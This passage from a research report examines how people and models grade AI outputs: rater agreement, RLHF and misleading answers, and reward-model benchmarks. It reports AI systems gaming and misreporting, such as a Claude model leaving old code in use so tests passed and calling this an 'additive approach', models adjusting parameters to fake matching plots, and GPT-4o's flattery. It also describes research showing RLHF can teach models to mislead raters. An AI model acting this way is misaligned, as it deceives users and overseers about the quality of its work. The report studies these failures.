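The middle column is Krippendorff's alpha. The right-hand column uses a different measure for each benchmark, so only the change within a row is meaningful. On news summaries, the judges clearly agreed more with each other after the edits, but their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. The same kind of edit to other requirements had almost no effect on how much the judges agreed with each other. The other two benchmarks showed no clear change in either kind of agreement, but the HealthBench edits affected only 15% of the test cases.

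The likely reason is that the editor had no way of knowing what the experts meant. Suppose judges must grade whether a summary covers the important content. Some look for the main point and others for every major fact. The editor can end the dispute by choosing the main point, but if the experts were looking for every major fact, all five judges will apply the wrong standard.

The test doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the margin of error on the summaries runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021. It also compared the judges with human ratings given under the old wording. Han and Kim didn't ask people to grade with the new rubrics, so their experiment can't show whether clearer wording would help experts agree with each other.

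### Criteria written with experts

Google Research had more success when people with relevant expertise wrote the criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed RubricsTree to grade an AI health assistant that uses data from wearable sensors and lab tests. A panel of one physician and eight health researchers and engineers reviewed about 4,000 real questions and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A typical criterion is whether the response uses a particular measurement that the question calls for, whereas an ordinary judge would rate how harmful the response is.

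The criteria form a tree, with broad skills at the top and single checks at the bottom. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If the tree starts with two branches and one of them has five checks, each of those checks has a weight of 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1. For each question, a language model selects the relevant checks and the program adjusts the weights to match.

The researchers tested how closely RubricsTree and an existing Google method, which scores responses on general principles, agreed with a panel of six experts. RubricsTree had an ICC of 0.876 with the experts, compared with 0.291 for the Google method, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431. Its kappa was highest for questions about the user's own health data, at 1.00, and lowest for medical explanations, at 0.66.

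These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of clear wording, because the two systems also differ in what they check and how they add up the results. Only one of the six experts was a physician, and the panel overlapped slightly with the one that wrote the criteria. The experts also seem to have answered RubricsTree's own questions. If so, the high kappa shows that people and models can agree on whether a response mentions a blood-sugar reading, but not that an expert judging without those questions would consider the highest-scoring response the best.

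In another test, which didn't depend on the experts' ratings, Zhang and colleagues gave the assistant false readings, such as invented sleep or glucose figures, and checked whether its responses scored lower. Scores fell in 97% to 100% of cases with RubricsTree, compared with 49% to 58% with the older method. RubricsTree is clearly good at catching responses built on wrong data, a fault that a specific check should catch.

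The contrast with Han and Kim's result suggests that precise criteria help when they contain information about what experts want. A model given only other models' disagreements doesn't have that information.

### Whole answers and single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test because it keeps the qualities the same and changes only how much text the expert judges at once. Six physicians graded 300 answers to real patients' questions. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and two language models wrote the rest. The physicians graded some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, in a partly randomised order. The table gives Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the number of options alone. The ranges come from two ways of combining the sentence grades.

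| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Grading one sentence at a time instead of a whole answer makes some qualities easier to judge and others harder. A physician can check a claim about a drug dose without reading the rest of the answer. Judging relevance requires the whole answer, since a sentence about side effects may look like a digression until the next one explains why it matters. Risks are hard to grade in either format because the physician has to notice that a warning is missing.

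Even the gain in agreement on correctness may come partly from how agreement was measured. Randolph's kappa, like Gwet's coefficient, is high when nearly everything passes, and in the sentence-by-sentence format GPT-4's answers scored 0.98 out of 1 for correctness and the doctors' answers 0.99. The format also raised the doctors' score, which was only 0.78 when their answers were graded whole.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

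No study has yet varied the rubric's wording and the information raters have about the user separately, while checking whether experts give the same response the same grade twice. Such an experiment might recruit 60 psychiatrists and have each one write down, before seeing any responses, what a good response should do. Half would use a broad rubric, and half would use a list of yes-or-no criteria written by psychiatrists. Within each half, some would see only the user's message, and others would also see the person's age, history and circumstances. Everyone would give each response an overall verdict as well, and grade some responses again a month later. A few responses would contain planted errors, so that the psychiatrists couldn't reach high agreement by passing everything.

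| Main cause of disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Slips and wavering | Psychiatrists differ from their own earlier grades almost as much as from each other |
| Vague wording | The yes-or-no criteria bring the overall verdicts closer together too |
| Missing information | The added history brings grades closer together under both rubrics |
| Different standards | Psychiatrists repeat their own grades and agree on the criteria, but split on the overall verdict along the lines they wrote down beforehand |

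The overall verdict is essential because the psychiatrists could agree perfectly on a rubric's 20 small questions and still disagree as much as ever about which response they would want a patient to read.

Parts of this design already have support. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before grading, and Borgohain and Mariathas call repeat grading the highest priority. Bologna and colleagues included repeat grading, but for only six answers per physician, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

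The easiest first step would be to ask the original three psychiatrists to score a sample of the 360 responses again. If each psychiatrist's new scores matched the old ones with an ICC of around 0.9, inconsistent scoring could explain little of their disagreement. If the ICC were closer to 0.3, much of what looks like a difference in clinical philosophy would be inconsistent scoring by each psychiatrist.

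## Can raters tell good work from work that looks good?

Raters can agree with each other, repeat their own grades perfectly and still be wrong if they all miss the same flaw. Anthropic's crowdworkers often missed broken web links, which take one click to check. Finding a made-up statistic, or a bug that appears only with unusual inputs, can take an hour, and raters often have a few minutes.

### How training can reward hidden flaws

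Suppose a share c of a policy's answers are correct. Raters approve correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, so the share of answers they approve is

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If another ten answers in every hundred become correct, approval rises by 0.10 × (80 − 50) = 3 percentage points. If raters instead start approving 60% of the wrong answers, approval rises by 0.50 × 10 = 5 percentage points. A confident tone is also easy to learn, while correct answers may be beyond the model's ability.

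The reward for correctness depends on the gap between how often raters approve correct answers and how often they approve wrong ones. If they approve 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, replacing ten wrong answers with correct ones gains 9 approvals on average. If they can't tell the difference, it gains none. Training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the policy can come to mislead raters without intending to.

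### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told five language models to answer some requests cautiously and others with authority, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

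| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 59 responses per tone, so the true error rates are uncertain, but a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false.

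Asking raters about each kind of error separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response next to a request it hadn't been written for. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors, although its facts hadn't changed. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their other answers, and a good impression could do the same. When different crowdworkers gave overall scores, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did.

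### Approval and correctness after RLHF

A tone that misleads raters matters more if training makes it common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

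On the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. On the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
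|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. If half the answers are correct, the gap between t and f is 1 minus twice the error rate. On that assumption, the gap in the first row falls from about 18 points to about 4, so by the end of training these raters' approval would have rewarded correct answers barely more than incorrect ones.

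The trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy.

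In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the reading experiment. The training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to about 480. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the shortened text. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

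In the formula, the policy had little chance of raising c, and a reward model that can't see the story has almost no gap between t and f. Training could therefore improve only the arguments. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy that could handle it, and let that policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. With the newer policy but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

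Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human evaluators also work with limited information. This is a weak defence, since the people in Wen and colleagues' study could read the passage. However, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the reading task with the Arena reward, and they didn't repeat the human study. The reward model's information was also limited in the programming experiment, but less severely, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short. That experiment is still reasonable evidence that a policy trained on a few easy tests can learn to get past people who write a few easy tests. The experiments don't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the grader has the information it needs.

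### Flattery and emotional support

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users rather than paid raters has misled people in real products. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with users, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The users who clicked thumbs-up probably did like the answers, but someone who enjoys being told that their business plan is brilliant may not find out that it isn't until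 the business fails.

Emotional support carries a similar risk. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two LLM judges judged both the friend and therapist replies more comforting than the default. The friend replies more often endorsed the user's view of events, for example by agreeing that a sister had acted out of spite, while the therapist replies more often suggested another interpretation.

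Two clinically trained raters then coded 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public rated these and 30 others, with about three people per reply. By majority vote, the public caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that both experts had identified, along with 86% of the instances of comforting and 67% of reframing. They also rated the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

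The missed endorsements are better evidence of a blind spot than the equal ratings. In the full set, the friend agreed with the user's explanation of events in only 13 more replies per hundred than the therapist did. Even if raters took a point off for each of these, the average would fall by just 0.13. The experts also agreed only moderately on endorsement (weighted kappa 0.40), and endorsement isn't always a fault. Someone whose landlord has cheated them may need to hear it. The study shows that untrained raters often overlook a behaviour that two experts can both see, but it doesn't show that the behaviour harmed anyone.

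### Four reasons a task is hard to grade

*Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or success is hard to check. Fuzziness has several causes that need different solutions.

| Why grading is hard | Example | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is expensive | A program with 500,000 lines of code | Pay for more review, or check random parts thoroughly |
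| The result comes late | A forecast of inflation two years from now | Wait, or use questions that events have already settled |
| The result never comes | A research agenda for making future AI safe | Grade the smaller steps that do produce results |
| People dispute the standard | An argument that eating meat is wrong | Grade the facts and logic separately from the conclusion |

A patient expert could discover how good a large program is, but a rater in a hurry has to rely on signs such as tidy formatting or passing tests. These signs can mislead. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed tests. More money or better tools would fix much of this problem.

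Spending more money doesn't help raters grade a forecast, but waiting for the outcome does. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, a common penalty is (0.7 − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, however eloquent the model's explanation is. One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, but the average penalty over hundreds of forecasts is informative.

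A research agenda may never get a result of this kind. If it fails, the idea may have been bad or the researchers may have been unlucky. Even if it succeeds, nobody sees what a rival agenda would have achieved with the same money. Experts therefore have to judge an agenda on its reasoning, and they may rate a plan highly only because it sounds good.

Moral arguments are hard to grade for another reason. Readers may understand every step and still reject a premise, and spending more money or time on grading won't settle whether they are right to do so. Raters may also approve an argument because they already agree with its conclusion, so training on their approval would teach a policy to predict what they believe.

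### Overselling on hard-to-check tasks

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that training on hard-to-check tasks has taught models to oversell their work. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and unusual projects, where the models skipped difficult parts, reported success and mentioned problems only in passing, if at all.

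In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks at the same time. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. The model described this in its report as an "additive approach" and admitted only when he asked directly that the conversion hadn't happened.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one reader reasoned that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On hard-to-check tasks, graders can't tell success from the appearance of success, so both earn the same reward. Training will tend to produce the appearance of success because it is easier to achieve.

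The weak point is the claim that good work and work that only looks good earn the same reward. If a grader catches even some failures, honest work has an advantage, and the outcome depends on how large that advantage is compared with the extra effort. Greenblatt didn't have access to the companies' training data and presents the cause as his best guess. It fits the pattern he reports, since the models mostly skipped parts that a program couldn't easily check. But Opus 4.5 also tended to stop near the limit on how much text it could process, and Opus 4.6, which has a much higher limit, stopped later. Some of the behaviour may therefore come from pressure in training to finish before running out of room.

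Other users reported similar experiences. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make his plots match instead of looking for the real errors. One commenter built a word game in which a model had to link words through common phrases, and the model learned to raise its score by insisting that uncommon phrases were common. This shows that training with an easily persuaded grader can teach a model to oversell, though the commenter had designed the game to allow it.

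The most substantial reply came from an employee of an AI company, who praised the essay but thought it left out the good news. The employee said that current models don't plot against their developers or deliberately cover up mistakes, and that they usually admit a mistake when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed, and had described the behaviour as a collection of bad habits rather than a plan.

Other commenters pointed out that employees in large organisations also exaggerate their achievements, for much the same reason. They added that many tasks become easier to check with time. The quality of a business strategy, for example, is much clearer after six months. Developers could ask users how earlier advice turned out and train on the answers. This would help with tasks whose results appear later, but not with research agendas or moral arguments.

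Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be much less serious within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thought they would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree. Anthropic soon announced that Opus 4.7 had improved on many of the behaviours, and several newer models have come out since. His essay describes one person's experience and has no data on how often the problems occurred, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring the improvement.

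### Grading research choices by their results

One way to stop a model from overselling is to grade what happens when someone acts on its advice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for the choice of experiments in AI research, which researchers usually call a matter of taste. In each of eight tasks, the model being tested tries to get the best score on a problem such as training a small language model. It describes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the tested model studies the results before proposing the next experiment. It has 40 hours on one graphics processor. The final grade comes from test data the model never sees, so a persuasive description doesn't raise the grade unless the experiment works.

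Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by human experts on the same task, out of 24 experts in total. Their measure is

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. A multiplier of 2.3 is like taking about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40.

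*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion to grade a related skill. It tested which proposal models preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The model may have worse judgment than the researchers, or it may disagree with them in cases where they are wrong. Measuring agreement with experts can't distinguish these explanations, but the results of the proposed research could. The two benchmarks tested different models on different skills, so they don't contradict each other.

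TasteVal can measure judgment by its outcome only because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with clear results that usually take less than ten minutes to score. In four tasks, they also hid how the score was calculated and gave no feedback on it, which is closer to ordinary research. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be chance, and the experts hadn't worked under the same restrictions. The benchmark also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't measure whether the model can tell which problems are worth solving. That judgment is a large part of setting a research agenda, and there may never be results to check it against.

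The models had weaknesses that the final score doesn't show directly. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Someone reading its research notes might not notice this, but a fresh test would show which improvements were only luck.

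### AI critiques as an aid to raters

When no test can show whether an output is good, another model can look for flaws and point them out to the rater. Checking a specific complaint is usually quicker than searching the whole output, so this can narrow the gap between the effort needed to hide a flaw and the effort needed to find it.

Early experiments with AI assistance at OpenAI were encouraging. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that people had planted to mislead. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that models trained as critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. Wen and colleagues point out that most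 research on AI assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

Critiques might also help raters grade emotional support. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the LLM judges' scores for endorsement agreed more closely with the experts' average (weighted kappa of 0.63 to 0.65) than the public's average did (0.41). Nobody tested whether the public would have caught more endorsement after seeing the judges' comments, but raters do respond to prompts to look for errors. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to check for particular errors, those people's overall scores were more closely related to the errors. A critique that reports a false error could therefore mislead raters.

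Good presentation can also fool an AI critic. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers described simple projects reasonably well if he told them not to trust the existing reports. On harder ones, a confident report sometimes convinced them that a failed project had succeeded, and they often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. He estimates that using reviewers and prompts designed for his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a critic needs to see the work itself and be told clearly what could be wrong with it.

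Jaffe and Sherburn gave their AI auditor the task, all the transcripts and all the logs, and had it look specifically for scores obtained by breaking the rules. It found no violations in the final submissions of four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. People confirmed each flagged submission, which guards against false alarms but can't reveal cheating the auditor missed.

### Testing whether grading keeps pace

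Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to find, though stronger critics may still find them. To learn which effect is larger, researchers could collect work from several generations of models on tasks where a slow check can establish whether the work is correct, such as programs with exhaustive tests. Raters would have a few minutes to judge each piece of work, some alone and some with an AI critique. The researchers would then train policies on each group's approval and have new raters judge the results.

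The main measure is the gap between how often raters approve correct work and how often they approve wrong work. Raters can still tell the two apart if the gap stays wide across model generations and after training. If it narrows while approval rises, more of the apparent progress comes from work that looks better without being correct more often. Accuracy alone could hide this, because raters who approve everything score as more accurate when models improve.

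Even if critiques help raters grade checkable tasks, they might not help with research agendas, which have no check, even a slow one. Forecasts and business plans offer a partial test, since raters can grade the reasoning today and compare their grades with outcomes a year later. If critiques bring grades closer to outcomes only on tasks with short, definite answers, there is little reason to trust them on research agendas.

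A smaller experiment could repeat the original human study on the repaired reading task, using answers from the policy that Chandna and colleagues trained with full access to the stories. The policy's accuracy rose by 23 points, but its remaining wrong answers could still be more convincing than before. If people approve a much larger share of wrong answers than they did before training, that would show that RLHF can make a model more accurate while making its mistakes harder to catch.

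## How reward-model accuracy is measured and what it predicts

A policy trained on a reward model also learns from everything the reward model's raters missed. Discovering this through a full training run is expensive, so developers first test the reward model on responses that already have labels. Its accuracy is the share of test items on which it gives the highest score to the response labelled best. The meaning of 75% accuracy depends on where the labels came from and how many responses each item has. Two reward models with the same accuracy can also produce very different policies.

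### Right answers and human choices

Some tests label one response as better for a reason that can be checked. The Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench*, released in 2024, pairs a good response with one that has a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. Other tests record which response was preferred by a person or by an LLM judge used in place of a person.

A perfect reward model would score 100% on a test with right answers, apart from mistakes in the answer key, but not on a test of human choices, because people disagree. If 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, a reward model can match at most 60% of their labels, by always picking A. A score of 65% may therefore be poor on a test with right answers but close to the maximum on a test of human choices.

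Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues published in 2024, has one part based on human choices and another based on right answers. *R-Align* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, used as a judge, scored 65.2% on PPE's human choices and 87.9% on a two-response version of RewardBench 2, a test with right answers. Some of this 23-point gap may come from harder comparisons in PPE, but some of it is disagreement among people that no judge could predict.

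Accuracy also depends on how many responses the model must choose from. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one model was right on 59.3% of RewardBench 2 items with two responses and 35.1% of items with four, where guessing gives 50% and 25%. If a model's scores for good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, a model that is right on 59.3% of pairs would be right on about 34% of sets of four, so both results are consistent with the same weak ability to tell good responses from bad. By the same calculation, Qwen3-14B's 87.9% on pairs would correspond to about 74% on sets of four.

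RMB, another benchmark from 2024, uses both formats, and its labels record preferences. According to *RM-OPD* (2026), a small judge, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 82.2% on RMB's safety and code items when comparing pairs, but 69.0% when it had to prefer the best response to all the others. RMB's overall score averages the two formats, for helpfulness and for harmlessness, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that half of it comes from the easier format. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports overall scores of 74.3% for its best judge and 73.8% for GPT-4o.

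### The six domains of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Older tests often reused prompts from the benchmarks that developers later use to evaluate the trained policy, which can overstate how well a reward model predicts those results. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, although the domains differ greatly in size.

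The last column of the table gives the highest score in each domain among the 25 leading systems that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025.

| Domain | Prompts | How the label was made | Best in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate | 82.9% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint such as "answer without the letter u" | 55.3% |
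| Maths | 183 | Models voted on the answer, then a person checked every item | 81.1% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied a rubric on when to refuse | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 97.6% |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote the items by hand, with some help from AI | 88.3% |

The single score combines labels that were determined in different ways. The precise-instructions category is the only one in which a verifier checks every label. The safety labels depend on how GPT-4o applies a rubric, so a reward model that evaluates refusals similarly has an advantage. Malik and colleagues tried to limit this advantage by avoiding cases on which users might reasonably disagree.

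The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers while scoring them above wrong ones. One question asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.8, blue 2.5 and brown 1.0 earns full credit, because every right answer beats the wrong one and the gap between the worst right answer and brown (1.5) is larger than the spread among the right answers (0.5). If it gave red 5.0, green 3.0, blue 1.5 and brown 1.0, the right answers would still beat brown, but it would lose the part of the score that depends on the gap, because the gap (0.5) would be smaller than the spread (3.5). Training on those scores would reward choosing red over blue far more than choosing blue over brown.

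Systems with nearly the same average had very different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, came first in 2025 with 77.2%, and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7%. The reward model was almost nine points better on Focus and 18 points worse on precise instructions. The average is therefore not a useful guide for a developer who wants a policy to follow formatting rules, and a program that checks those rules would probably be a better grader.

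More recent results for small and medium-sized models don't show a dramatic change. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports an overall score of 74.4% for a reward model built on Qwen3-32B. *BiArbiter* (November 2026) reports 95.6% on Focus and 44.4% on precise instructions for a 4-billion-parameter model. Both scores are higher than Claude Opus 4's in 2025, but 44.4% is still low for something a short program can check.

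Training can also improve a grader in one domain and damage it in another. Training lowered BiArbiter's score on Ties from 87.2% to 78.8%, apparently because the model learned to separate all responses more sharply, including equally good ones. *VERA* (2026) describes a judge that adapted to Arena votes and another model's verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on safety fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, although it improved in the other five domains.

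### Errors in the answer key

If a benchmark item is mislabelled, a reward model that chooses the correct answer is marked wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for mislabelled items by testing 114 models on seven benchmarks. Stronger models are more likely to choose the labelled answer when the label is correct, even on hard items, so a label is suspect if they are less likely to choose it.

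This test flagged as suspect 21% of the precise-instruction labels analysed in RewardBench 2, 10% in Factuality and Focus, 9% in Maths and 7% in Safety. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of suspect labels to be wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. If those rates hold for precise instructions, a perfect grader might score only slightly above 80% on that subset.

Many of these cases are disputes over the standard. The program correctly identifies a response that satisfies its constraint, but a response that breaks the constraint may serve the user better. Other cases are plain mistakes. For example, one item in the first RewardBench, taken from an older test, is about business etiquette in Japan, and the response labelled best includes the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

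Land and Bikel also found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B, which ranks high on RewardBench 2, chose the suspect answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar reward models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or chosen methods that raised its scores on them. Its training data isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell which. Either way, some of its score probably comes from fitting the benchmarks. One limitation of the study is that GPT-5.4, the referee, could make the same mistakes as the other strong models.

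### Agreement with voters by domain

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of two reward models with real human votes from Arena. Arena had trained one of the models on more than five million human preferences. The other, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is public. The table shows the share of votes each model predicted correctly, excluding ties.

| Kind of request | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
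|---|---|---|
| Maths | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Votes on maths are the easiest to predict, probably because many voters can recognise a wrong answer and nearly all of them vote against it. Coding also has right answers, but Arena's reward model predicts votes on it no better than votes on everyday requests, perhaps because few voters run both programs before choosing. The samples are small, with 120 votes for maths and 376 for everyday requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

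The public reward model is barely more accurate than guessing on coding. It belongs to the same family as the model that scored well on RewardBench 2 but uses a different base model. Arena's reward model was trained on data from visitors to the same site, so its lead may come from fitting their preferences.

The choice of reward model also affects which AI system looks best. Li and colleagues used two reward models to rank 18 systems on everyday requests, and the rankings correlated at only 0.25. The correlations in the other three domains were between 0.35 and 0.62. They rose to between 0.84 and 0.99 when the rankings also used questions with right answers, partly because both rankings then shared that data.

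### The noise ceiling

Whether 74% is a good score depends on how noisy the votes are. Suppose that for each pair of responses there is a majority view, the response most raters would prefer. One rater's label matches it with probability q, and the reward model's choice matches it with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, the two agree when both match the majority view or both miss it:

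measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If a rater picks the majority view with probability q = 0.8 and a reward model picks it with probability a = 0.95, the model matches the rater's label with probability 0.76 + 0.01, or 77%. A reward model that almost always picks the majority view would therefore appear to be wrong on nearly a quarter of the test. Two raters agree even less often, at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The reward model predicts a rater's label better than another rater does only because it makes fewer random mistakes. A perfect reward model, with a = 1, would score q, so q is the noise ceiling.

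| Chance that a label matches the majority view (q) | Two raters agree | Noise ceiling | Score if a = 0.95 | Score if a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% | 77% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 68% | 60% |

Label noise also shrinks the measured gap between good and mediocre reward models. The two models in the last columns differ by 20 points when the labels are perfect but by only 8 when q is 0.7, so a developer would then need a much larger test set to tell them apart.

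The formula also works backwards. In GDPval, the test of professional work, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automatic grader 66% of the time. If two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², then

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.71 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.82

a = (0.66 − 0.18) / (0.82 − 0.18) ≈ 0.75

Under these assumptions, a single expert picks the majority view 82% of the time and the grader picks it 75% of the time. This 7-point gap is slightly larger than the 5-point gap between 71% and 66%.

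This is only an illustration, because the formula ignores ties and assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the experts' errors. If attractive slides mislead both, the grader and the experts will agree more often, and the grader will appear more accurate than it is.

The formula also treats every pair as equally hard. Suppose experts are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half. Two experts would agree 75% of the time, and a perfect grader would also score 75%, but the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. In general, the ceiling lies between the raters' agreement rate and the formula's q, which for GDPval means between 71% and 82%. A grader that scores 66% may therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it. To find out which, OpenAI would need many experts to judge the same pairs.

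Reward models may still have room to improve when their scores plateau. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models to predict the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, and none reached an AUROC of 0.74 from the text alone. When they added four measurements, such as the response's length and whether it was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84. The choices were more predictable than the first results suggested, although a reward model that predicts them from length may be learning a pattern that developers don't want.

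### Judging agents that use a computer

More careful labels raise the ceiling on measured accuracy. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that carefully labeling 1,019 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a computer or phone took about 800 hours of human work. Three people independently reviewed every screenshot and action in each attempt. If they disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded, two senior reviewers examined the attempt together and decided. Reviewers failed an agent that guessed an answer without finding it on the computer, even if the guess was correct.

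The researchers then tested 27 models as judges. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On 284 hard cases, mostly attempts that had divided the three reviewers, it scored 69.7%, and the average judge scored 52%. About 70% of the hard cases were failures, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have done about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models may do better, and the researchers chose the hard cases to expose mistakes, so these scores don't show how often judges go wrong in ordinary use.

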